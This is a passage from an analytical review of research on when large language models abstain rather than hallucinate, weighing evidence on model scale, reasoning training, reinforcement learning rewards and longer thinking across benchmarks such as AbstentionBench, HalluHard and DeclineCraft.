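| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 51.8% |
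| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The rates are very high partly because the judge counts a claim as a hallucination even if it is true but only partly supported by its source. In the research questions, models cited a real source for most of their claims but attributed something to it that the judge couldn't confirm.

Within the GPT-5 family, larger models did much better in law and programming but only slightly better in research and medicine. The newer GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 in all four subjects, including a 20-point drop in medicine. A later training cut-off is unlikely to be the main reason for the gains in medicine and research, because Fan and colleagues chose guidelines and papers that were public by 2023, and GPT-5's training data runs to September 2024.

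Newer models do not do better on every test. On the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), which also measures hallucination rather than abstention, OpenAI's older o3 had the lowest average rate, 15.5%. GPT-5.5 had 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 17.8%, both with thinking on. These gaps are small, but there is no sign of progress on those tasks.

### More knowledge or more abstention?

The HalluHard rate falls whether a model replaces a made-up court case with the correct one or with "I'm not sure which case established this". Fan and colleagues instructed the program that extracts claims to skip expressions of uncertainty, and their judge doesn't count any that remain as hallucinations. A model could therefore get a very low rate by making a few safe claims and declining to say more.

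Fan and colleagues sample up to five claims from each response, so a model can't lower its hallucination rate just by padding a reply with easy facts. But this sampling doesn't show how many claims a model chose not to make. Showing that would require the number of claims and abstentions at each model size, and their results by size include only hallucination rates.

More knowledge is still the likelier explanation for most of the fall. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on their short questions than in the long conversations, where abstention was probably too rare to account for drops of 13 or 20 points. Knowledge also seems to explain the programming results. GPT-5-nano invented something in 57% of its Python responses and GPT-5 in 29%, and a model usually avoids inventing a function by knowing the real one.

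Two Claude models allow a further check because they were tested on both HalluHard and Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HalluHard (79.5% against 65.6%) but a lower one on AA-Omniscience (26% against 48%), where the rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. The larger model seems to have more knowledge but also to guess more readily when it lacks the answer. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models to answer only if confident, while the HalluHard prompt pushes them to cite sources. Even with that difference, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models hallucinate less because they abstain more.

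Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study, HALoGEN by Ravichander and colleagues, which found a similar split. Larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where the right response was to decline.

### Which claim about scale survives?

Scale may still affect abstention. The Llama comparison covers one model family from 2024 and averages over very different questions, and the DeclineCraft correlations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Larger models are more reliable if reliability means making fewer false statements.

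Neither a larger size nor a later release date reliably makes a model better at abstaining. Size predicts fairly well how often a model will know the answer, but it poorly predicts whether the model will abstain when it doesn't. That seems to depend more on the developer's training choices. On the AA-Omniscience leaderboard of November 2026, two of the strongest models available, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, had hallucination rates of 11% and 69%.

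## Whether reasoning training makes models abstain less

Researchers have blamed reasoning training more directly than any other training choice for making models abstain less. They claim that when a developer turns a chat model into a reasoning model, it starts answering questions on which it would previously have abstained. If they are right, the models that do best on hard problems may also be the most likely to give a dog's owner a dose without asking for the dog's weight.

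To support the claim that reasoning training makes models abstain less, an experiment must compare models that differ only in that training. It must also allow for the longer outputs that reasoning models need compared with chat models. Most of the experiments use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### A drop of 24 points

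Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from and reported that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The figures below are averages over the datasets in AbstentionBench.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Reasoning, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
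| Qwen 2.5 32B | Chat | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning, made from Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

The 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report is in percentage points. They don't say so, but their table shows that recall fell by 20 points in the first pair and 28 in the second, an average of 24. The relative drops are larger, at 30% and 39%, so the reasoning models abstained on roughly a third fewer of the questions that called for it.

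These pairs are good for isolating the effect of reasoning training because each reasoning model inherited its architecture and pretraining from its partner. Unsuccessful training can't explain the drop, because both reasoning models answered more questions correctly. The F1 scores also fell, so better precision didn't make up for the lost recall.

Recall also fell on the maths and science questions, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. Llama 3.3 already solved more than 97% of the answerable problems in two school maths datasets, UMWP and the one made from GSM8K. With its extra reasoning training, R1 Distill did slightly worse on those problems and abstained much less on their unanswerable versions.

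However, both reasoning models learned through supervised training on written-out reasoning, which uses no reward, so neither pair tests reinforcement learning directly. Reinforcement learning could still have affected R1 Distill indirectly, because DeepSeek used it to train R1.

Reasoning training might make models abstain less because its examples lack abstentions, rather than because they contain long reasoning. Further training can weaken any behavior that the new examples don't include, and a collection of worked solutions probably contains few abstentions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on short answers to the same problems would help to separate the two explanations, but Kirichenko and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

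### Was the test fair to reasoning models?

The chat models stayed under their own 4,000-token limit in 99.8% of responses. But a reasoning model that reached the 4,000-token limit on its thinking would have had to answer, even if further thinking might have revealed that a fact was missing.

The token limit can't explain the whole drop. On the cut GSM8K problems and UMWP, R1 Distill usually finished its reasoning without reaching the limit, often in under 512 tokens, and its recall still fell. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and raising the limit generally left abstention unchanged or lowered it, so a limit above 4,000 would probably not close the gap.

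R1 Distill had a different problem on some datasets. It kept reasoning in the space for its answer, after the marker that was supposed to end its thinking, so the judge would have read thinking instead of a final answer. Thinking contains more expressions of uncertainty than final answers do, so this fault probably raised R1 Distill's measured recall, if it had any effect.

Reasoning models may also have scored lower on abstention because s1.1 was given a "Final Answer:" cue, because the models remembered the complete versions of well-known questions, or because the judge, which nobody had checked on their responses, misgraded them. On the maths and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues had s1.1 always take the most probable next token, but sampled the chat models' responses with some randomness. That difference seems harmless, since s1.1 showed a similar pattern when they sampled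 it the same way as the chat models.

These flaws make the exact size of the drop doubtful, but their combined error would have to be large to produce gaps of 20 and 28 points if there were no real drop. Other researchers have since found similar problems using different tests.

### Reinforcement learning in Tülu 3

Kirichenko and colleagues use Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, to provide some direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Its developers released a copy of each model after every stage of training, so researchers can see what each stage did.

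| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

In the last training stage, abstention recall fell by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe as a surprising degradation. These drops are much smaller than the 24-point drop in the other pairs, and the preference training just before this stage had raised recall by ten points.

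The supervised stage sharply lowered recall on questions with missing context, even though it improved abstention on most other kinds. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too few questions of this type. The drop supports the more ordinary explanation for R1 Distill and s1.1, because this stage, which was meant to teach instruction following, also reduced one kind of abstention.

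Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu 3 model built on the same base. The two developers' different choices in later training therefore made a 15-point difference, several times the effect of Tülu's reinforcement learning. The real gap could be wider, since Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, one of AbstentionBench's sources.

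Tülu 3 is only a weak test of the claim that reasoning training makes models abstain less. Its reinforcement learning covered maths and instruction-following tasks that a program can check, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe a separate thinking stage only for R1 Distill and s1.1. Developers who want a model to reason at length may train it much more intensively.

### The "hallucination tax"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a much larger effect. They used reinforcement learning to train two chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0.

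They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 altered school maths problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 altered competition problems of their own. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know." in a box if it didn't know the answer.

In one of the altered problems, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem the set starts at 1, so it runs to 69 and the erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues deleted the starting point. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That is correct for the set from 27 to 44, but the set from 18 to 52 also fits the problem, with 21 erased.

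Reinforcement learning lowered the refusal rate for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP. Shi and colleagues report that the reduction could exceed 80%. This must be a relative figure, because before training the models declined on average no more than about 20% of the questions across the three sets, too few for the rate on any one set to fall by 80 percentage points.

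So the models' refusal rates had little room to fall, and two of the four had never been chat models. The scoring also counted only the exact boxed phrase as a refusal, so a model that replied "the starting number is missing" would have failed. Part of the fall could come from models learning to put a number in the box every time, although the prompt had given them the exact phrase to put there instead.

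### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows refusal rates first after ordinary reinforcement learning, then after training on the mixture.

| Model | Altered school maths | Factual questions | Altered competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
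| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

After training on the mixture, the three larger models declined more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from declining 30% of the UMWP questions to declining 85%. The smallest model's behavior barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. A 1% share had almost no effect on any of the four models.

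This comparison is the best evidence about cause in these studies. Both runs started from the same models and used the same algorithm and reward scheme, and nine tenths of the problems were still ordinary competition maths. Yet one run produced models that almost never declined to answer, while the other produced models that usually did. Reinforcement learning on hard maths therefore doesn't have to destroy abstention, but it does when the developer never rewards a model for abstaining, as one would expect from the incentive to guess.

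The remedy lowered accuracy by up to five points on GSM8K and by three to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy dropped from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from over-abstention, but Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models declined answerable problems. The training data could have encouraged over-abstention. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems, and when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that only 87% of its alterations were sound. In the rest, the model being trained may have earned a reward for declining a problem it could have solved.

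The 99% on factual questions is the least convincing result in the table. All the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths problems, so a model that had learned to decline anything that didn't look like maths would also have scored close to 100%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but testing that would require including factual questions that the models can answer.

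### Chat and reasoning versions of newer models

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared chat and reasoning versions of six models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B, Falcon-H1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe these as six families, though the two Qwen3 models belong to the same one. The reasoning version of Llama was DeepSeek's R1 distillation.

The study used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set that combines the altered problems in QuestBench with complete ones. Models could write up to 10,000 tokens. The prompt included a warning that the task might lack information and an instruction to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as the model noticed missing information.

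Every reasoning model was less accurate at abstaining on the unanswerable questions than at answering the answerable ones. The six chat models showed the opposite pattern overall, mainly because of four of them. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the difference.

They tested the gap between the two accuracies statistically. On a log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the gap was 1.67 larger for reasoning models, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 1.80. This is strong evidence of a difference, but a change in either accuracy could widen the gap. For example, if a hypothetical chat model answers 70% of the answerable questions correctly and abstains on 80% of the unanswerable ones, both of the reasoning models below would have a gap 1.67 larger.

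| | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 70% | 80% |
| Reasoning model that only answers better | 92.5% | 80% |
| Reasoning model that only abstains less | 70% | 43% |

Only the second reasoning model has become worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues plot the two accuracies for each pair and describe the reasoning models as worse at abstaining, so the truth is probably between these extremes. We can't tell from the gap alone how much abstention fell, and the gap isn't comparable to the 24 points from AbstentionBench.

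Tsvilodub and colleagues' pairs are also less closely matched. Kirichenko and colleagues compared R1 Distill 70B and s1.1 with the chat models they were made from, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues chose models that had both a chat and a reasoning variant available. A developer may have trained the two variants separately, using different data for more than the reasoning training. Qwen3-32B lets users turn thinking on or off, so that pair may compare two settings of one model, which wouldn't test training at all.

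Still, the study answers some of the doubts about AbstentionBench. It uses newer models, a token limit two and a half times as high, and a more recent judge, Qwen3-30B. Reasoning models had the larger gap even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to abstain. But the study isn't fully independent of AbstentionBench. Half of its questions come from that benchmark, and the judge's prompt is nearly the same, including the label for whether the model should have abstained.

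### How people did on the same kinds of question

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people notice the missing information in these questions. They recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. The 24 chosen questions were a mix of school maths and common sense, and half were unanswerable. Each person saw six, classified each as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

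People usually recognised the unanswerable questions, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than people. The difference was 1.03 on the same log-odds scale, so the odds of a correct abstention were about 2.8 times as high for people.

The human results also fit the prediction that spotting a gap in a problem should take no more effort than solving a complete one. People's response times for answerable and unanswerable questions differed by only about 3%, though with so few people the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 13% in one direction to 21% in the other). The reasoning models, by contrast, wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

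The conditions favoured people in several ways. They saw an example of each kind of question first, and a reminder of what "not definitively answerable" means stayed on the screen. They only had to press a button, while a model had to abstain in its own words. The researchers excluded a third of the participants from the analysis for failing the attention check, and had picked the 24 questions partly because they sounded natural.

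The human study makes it unlikely that the questions are simply too subtle, but it can't show why reasoning models miss them. The comparison with chat models is more useful for explaining that.

### OpenAI's models

Some results for OpenAI's models suggest otherwise. In AbstentionBench, its reasoning model o1 had an average recall of 66%, only three points below the chat model GPT-4o, and it answered more questions correctly (80% against 75%). The two models are not a matched pair. But if reasoning training had lowered o1's recall by the same 24 points, its starting model would have needed a recall of about 90%, and the best chat model in the study reached 71%. Either o1's training lowered its recall much less, or OpenAI reversed most of the drop.

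OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that doesn't change over time. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more of them than the chat models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may use their thinking to recognise when they don't know an answer.

That comparison is biased against GPT-4o. OpenAI's contractors wrote the questions, and most questions had to draw a false answer from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to be included. A question that both models declined would usually have been left out. The set therefore over-represents questions that GPT-4o answers when it shouldn't, which makes other models look more cautious by comparison. The announcement doesn't give the percentage of questions each model declined, so it is hard to judge whether the bias could explain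 the whole difference.

OpenAI's later *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) does give figures, comparing a small GPT-5 model with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If the two models know roughly the same amount, almost all of o4-mini's extra guesses were wrong.

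Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are reasoning models, so the table can't show whether reasoning training lowers abstention. That would take a chat model from the same generation, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-main-mini, which isn't in the comparison. The table does show that reasoning training doesn't by itself determine how often a model abstains. Someone who tested only o4-mini could easily conclude that reasoning models never admit ignorance, which is the opposite of what gpt-5-thinking-mini's results suggest.

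SimpleQA questions all have answers, whereas the experiments that show the clearest harm from reasoning training mostly use questions that lack one, often because someone removed a fact. A model could become better at declining questions about obscure facts and worse at noticing that a maths problem is incomplete. Even on factual questions, the results don't all favour reasoning, since Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than chat models.

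### Do the results apply to the strongest current models?

None of the matched comparisons includes chat and reasoning versions of a current frontier model. Shi and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used models with 4 to 32 billion. The two pairs in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Outside researchers would struggle to make a matched comparison of frontier models because they can't see how the training of one commercial model differs from that of another.

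The harm could well be smaller in frontier models. Developers have known about the problem since at least 2025, and they can mix some unanswerable problems into training with little effort. Tsvilodub and colleagues raised abstention in four small reasoning models by giving them more reinforcement learning that included unanswerable questions.

It is unclear whether companies do this. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 both ran at high effort settings on AA-Omniscience, yet Fable guessed far more often when it didn't know the answer. Because models differ this much, the 24-point drop in two older open models is a poor basis for predicting how any particular new reasoning model will behave.

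## Whether thinking longer makes a model abstain less

Reasoning training changes a model's parameters, so if the model abstains less afterwards, the cause could be the new training examples rather than the thinking itself. Researchers can test the effect of thinking separately by varying how much the same trained model writes before it answers. The result also matters to users, because many products let them turn thinking on or choose an effort setting.

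Thinking longer makes some models abstain much less, has little effect on others and makes a few abstain more.

### Cutting the thinking short

Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's thinking after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it give a final answer on the four maths and science datasets in AbstentionBench. With higher limits, s1.1 answered more of the complete questions correctly, but its abstention recall didn't improve on the cut GSM8K problems and got worse on UMWP, the set of altered school maths problems.

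In the same test on R1 Distill, raising the token limit made little difference on GSM8K and UMWP, where the model rarely reached it. On the science and maths exam questions, where the model used the extra tokens, accuracy generally rose and recall generally fell.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favor definite, confident answers, so a model that thinks longer is more likely to arrive at one. This can't fully explain the behavior of s1.1, whose reasoning training used no reward. Its tendency to answer may also come from the worked solutions it was trained to imitate, or from the earlier training of Qwen 2.5.

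Part of the fall in recall may be less worrying than it looks, because longer limits could lower recall simply by letting the model finish its work. After 512 tokens, s1.1 may be halfway through a calculation and write "cannot be determined" because it has no result yet. It would then abstain on complete questions as well as flawed ones. Testing this would require the abstention rate on complete questions at each limit, but Kirichenko and colleagues plot only accuracy and recall.

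They also varied the effort setting that OpenAI offers for o1. The table shows abstention recall on questions with the context removed.

| Effort | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths exams (MMLU) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 71% | 63% |
| Medium (default) | 95% | 70% | 78% |
| High | 95% | 68% | 60% |

Raising o1's effort setting made almost no difference on the maths questions. On the science questions, recall rose by 15 points and then fell by 18, which is hard to explain by the length of the thinking alone. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the setting changes, so it is unclear whether the rise and fall is noise or specific to o1.

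On the flawed research problems that Son and colleagues collected, GPT-OSS-120B also identified eight fewer of the 99 flaws at high reasoning effort than at medium.

### Thinking on and off in DeclineCraft

Thakur and colleagues ran the largest comparison with fixed parameters. Thirteen of the models they tested let users turn thinking on or off, and the researchers asked each one the 300 questions about newer Minecraft features both ways. The table gives the average correct abstention rate for each model family, with thinking off and then on.

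| Family | Models | Without documents | With one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 6 | 34% → 16% | 48% → 59% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 | 8% → 2% | 41% → 29% |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 11% → 8% | 82% → 69% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 17% → 3% | 58% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 45% → 7% | 88% → 74% |

Without documents, thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The fall was statistically significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. The four models that had abstained on at least 40% of the questions with thinking off lost between 20 and 38 points each. Several of the others had hardly abstained with thinking off, so their rates couldn't fall much.

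With one search, the average change was only −0.9 points because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The six Qwen3 models abstained more with thinking on, by an average of 11.6 points, although the 32-billion-parameter version didn't change. The other seven models, from four other families, all abstained less, also by an average of 11.6 points. The near-zero average therefore depends on how many Qwen3 models Thakur and colleagues included. They chose that family because it comes in many sizes.

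The split remains when models can request more searches. Averaging the published rates gives a gain of about 8 points for Qwen3 and a loss of about 9 for the other seven.

### Where the lost abstentions went

Each model received the same questions twice, with thinking off and with it on, so Thakur and colleagues could track how individual responses changed. The counts below cover all 13 models. The "answer" rows are sums of their per-model results.

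| Change when thinking is turned on | Without documents | With one search |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention became a denial | 372 | 315 |
| Denial became an abstention | 51 | 133 |
| Abstention became an answer | 309 | 156 |
| Answer became an abstention | 132 | 355 |
| Pairs of responses compared | 3,404 | 3,584 |

Without documents, 681 abstentions disappeared with thinking. Slightly more than half of them became premise denials, in which the model claims without evidence that the item doesn't exist. The lenient rule counts these denials as abstentions, so the average fall in abstention nearly disappears under that rule. But thinking also led to more guessing, as 309 abstentions turned into answers, more than twice the number of answers that turned into abstentions.

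The single-search column combines two patterns. In the Qwen3 models, 283 answers became abstentions and only 61 abstentions became answers, seemingly because thinking let these models check the retrieved pages and detect that the fact was missing. In the other seven models, 214 abstentions became denials and 52 denials became abstentions. Changes between abstaining and answering nearly balanced out in these models (95 against 72).

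Gemma 4 31B is the clearest example of the second pattern. Its correct abstention rate fell from 83% to 65% with thinking on. Denials account for all of the drop, since the eleven abstentions that became answers were offset by eleven answers that became abstentions.

Abstaining less can also raise accuracy on answerable questions. With one search, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 79% of these questions with thinking off and 96% with thinking on, and its accuracy score rose from 57% to 70%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same in both cases, so the gain came from answering more often. But it also answered more often when the documents did not contain the answer, where it should have abstained. Qwen3 8B improved on both kinds of question with thinking on. Its correct abstention rate rose from 35% to 63% and its accuracy rose by four points, while it still attempted 98% of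 the answerable questions.

The figures for Qwen3.5 are less reliable than the rest. Thakur and colleagues gave models up to 16,000 tokens and excluded any question on which either response reached that limit before giving a final answer. For Qwen3.5 35B without documents, this left only 129 of the 300 questions. A model may repeat itself until it runs out of tokens because it doesn't know the answer, so the excluded questions may not be typical.

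### Longer thinking about factual questions

In the DeclineCraft comparison, thinking was either on or off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought. It tested them on three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. The FRAMES questions require combining several facts. Every question had an answer, and the models couldn't search.

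Researchers changed the effort setting for some models and the number of thinking tokens for others. For the open Qwen3 and R1 Distill models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking, which made it continue.

Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, so it is lower than the AA-Omniscience rate would be for the same responses. The table shows how the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA changed with longer thinking in the seven models for which they report a clear trend.

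| Model | What they changed | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Effort setting | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Effort setting | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | Effort setting | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Effort setting | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token budget | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | Effort setting | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Added "Wait" | more than −12 |

The other seven models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no consistent trend in wrong answers. Longer thinking rarely made models more accurate. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed.

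When accuracy stays level, extra wrong answers must come from questions the model previously declined. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by taking the questions that the model got wrong at only one of two levels of thinking and comparing its responses to each question at both levels.

Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong at lower effort but not at higher effort, it abstained on 93.1% at higher effort and answered the other 6.9% correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.8% of the equivalent questions. So these models made fewer errors mainly because they abstained more often, while recalling few additional correct answers.

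Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at higher effort but not at lower effort, it had abstained on 95.0% at lower effort and answered the other 5% correctly. Neither this 95.0% nor the 93% for Grok-3 mini is a share of all the questions, so they don't mean that Grok-3 mini abstained on 93% of SimpleQA or that gpt-oss-20b answered nearly everything it had previously declined.

The 25-point rise in wrong answers is better evidence than the 95% figure that gpt-oss-20b became more willing to guess. SimpleQA is hard for a small model, so the model presumably abstained on most of the questions it didn't get wrong at low effort. If so, nearly all of its new errors had to come from those questions.

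OpenAI suggested that its early reasoning models declined more SimpleQA questions because thinking helped them recognise what they didn't know. Grok-3 mini's results fit that explanation, but the results of four later OpenAI models don't, because those models gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA when they thought for longer.

Most of the models were instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 weren't, because with that instruction they had declined more than 80% of the questions. The size of the rise in GPT-5 mini's wrong answers therefore isn't directly comparable to the rise in gpt-oss-20b's.

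### How a guess becomes a confident answer

Zhao and colleagues examined gpt-oss-20b's thinking for an explanation. In one case, the model tried to recall when AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, had honored someone. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and then abstained. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and eventually wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong.

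They compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. A model generates each token based on everything it has written so far, so a date it first wrote as a guess can later influence its reasoning as if it were evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far into the thinking the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They take this as a sign that, at high effort, the model settles on wrong answers earlier and then defends them.

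High-effort thinking was more than eight times as long, so these relative positions don't show that the model commits to an answer any sooner. If low-effort thinking is 100 tokens long, the wrong answer appears after about 46 tokens. At eight times that length, the wrong answer appears 17.2% of the way through 800 tokens, or after about 138. The answer would appear later at high effort, even though a larger share of the thinking follows it. The quoted example is still a plausible account of how extra thinking leads to guessing.

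### Why more thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. They consider facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, *p̂* the trained model, and *R̂* the answer it gives after any amount of thinking. Everything the model writes comes from *p̂*, so

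*I*(*A*; *R̂* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model held before it began to think. If there are *m* equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

Pr(*R̂* ≠ *A* | *c*) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*

For a birthday, *m* is 365. If training taught the model nothing about this person, *I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) is zero, and the model must fail to give the correct date at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (Random guessing actually fails more than 99% of the time, so the bound is loose.)

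The inequality counts an abstention as a failure to give the correct answer, so it limits accuracy without determining how often a model will abstain. The share of wrong answers is

Pr(wrong) = Pr(answers) × Pr(wrong | answers)

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 16 right and 24 wrong. If thinking longer makes it answer 80 questions, with still only 16 right, its wrong answers rise to 64.

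The model could also use the extra thinking to work out that it has no good reason to prefer one date over another, and then abstain, so this argument doesn't imply that it will answer more often. Zhao and colleagues observed a tendency to answer more in some models, and they leave its cause for future research.

The argument also doesn't apply when the model can search, because search brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. That leaves abstentions at about 42% before and 39% after, so the model replaced wrong answers with correct ones while abstaining about as often. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers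 by over ten percentage points.

### When thinking spoils a correct answer

Thinking can also make a model worse on questions that it should answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3 models of five sizes, with thinking off and on, on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. The middle columns below are shares of all the questions. The last column is the share of the answers a model had right without thinking that it lost with thinking.

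| Model size | Right without thinking | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 5.4% | 12.3% | 22% |
| 4B | 39.8% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 15% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14% |
| 14B | 59.1% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 11% |
| 32B | 61.2% | 6.3% | 10.2% | 10% |

Thinking helped overall, with a net gain of roughly four to seven points at every size, but the models lost between a tenth and a fifth of the answers they originally had right. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the 8B model lost 7.5% of its originally correct answers, but their formula and table show that this figure is a share of all questions. The share of originally correct answers that the model lost is almost twice as high.

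In many of these losses, the model's reasoning showed signs of doubt, such as "But wait" or "Hmm, not sure". The model was able to produce the right answer but reasoned its way to a different one. Some answers would probably also change if a model answered twice with random sampling, so thinking may not have caused every loss.

The model had the fact, so this failure is different from a lack of abstention. Saying "I don't know" would have avoided the error but lost a correct answer, so answering directly was better. Abstaining is the better response when gpt-oss-20b guesses at a date it has never learned, since answering directly doesn't help there.

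Wang and colleagues mark each response as correct or not, so an abstention counts as wrong. The "right → wrong" column may therefore include correct answers that became abstentions, and the "wrong → right" column may include questions that the model first declined. Their training method for reducing the problem also rewards only correct answers, so it could make a model better at keeping its correct answers without making it more likely to admit ignorance.

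### What predicts the direction?

The effect of longer thinking depends more on the model than on anything else these researchers varied. On SimpleQA, the same change in effort setting made gpt-oss-20b guess more and Grok-3 mini guess less. In DeclineCraft, two generations of models from one developer, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, moved in opposite directions when given documents. Nobody has identified the difference in training that would explain this, so the effect is hard to predict for an untested model.

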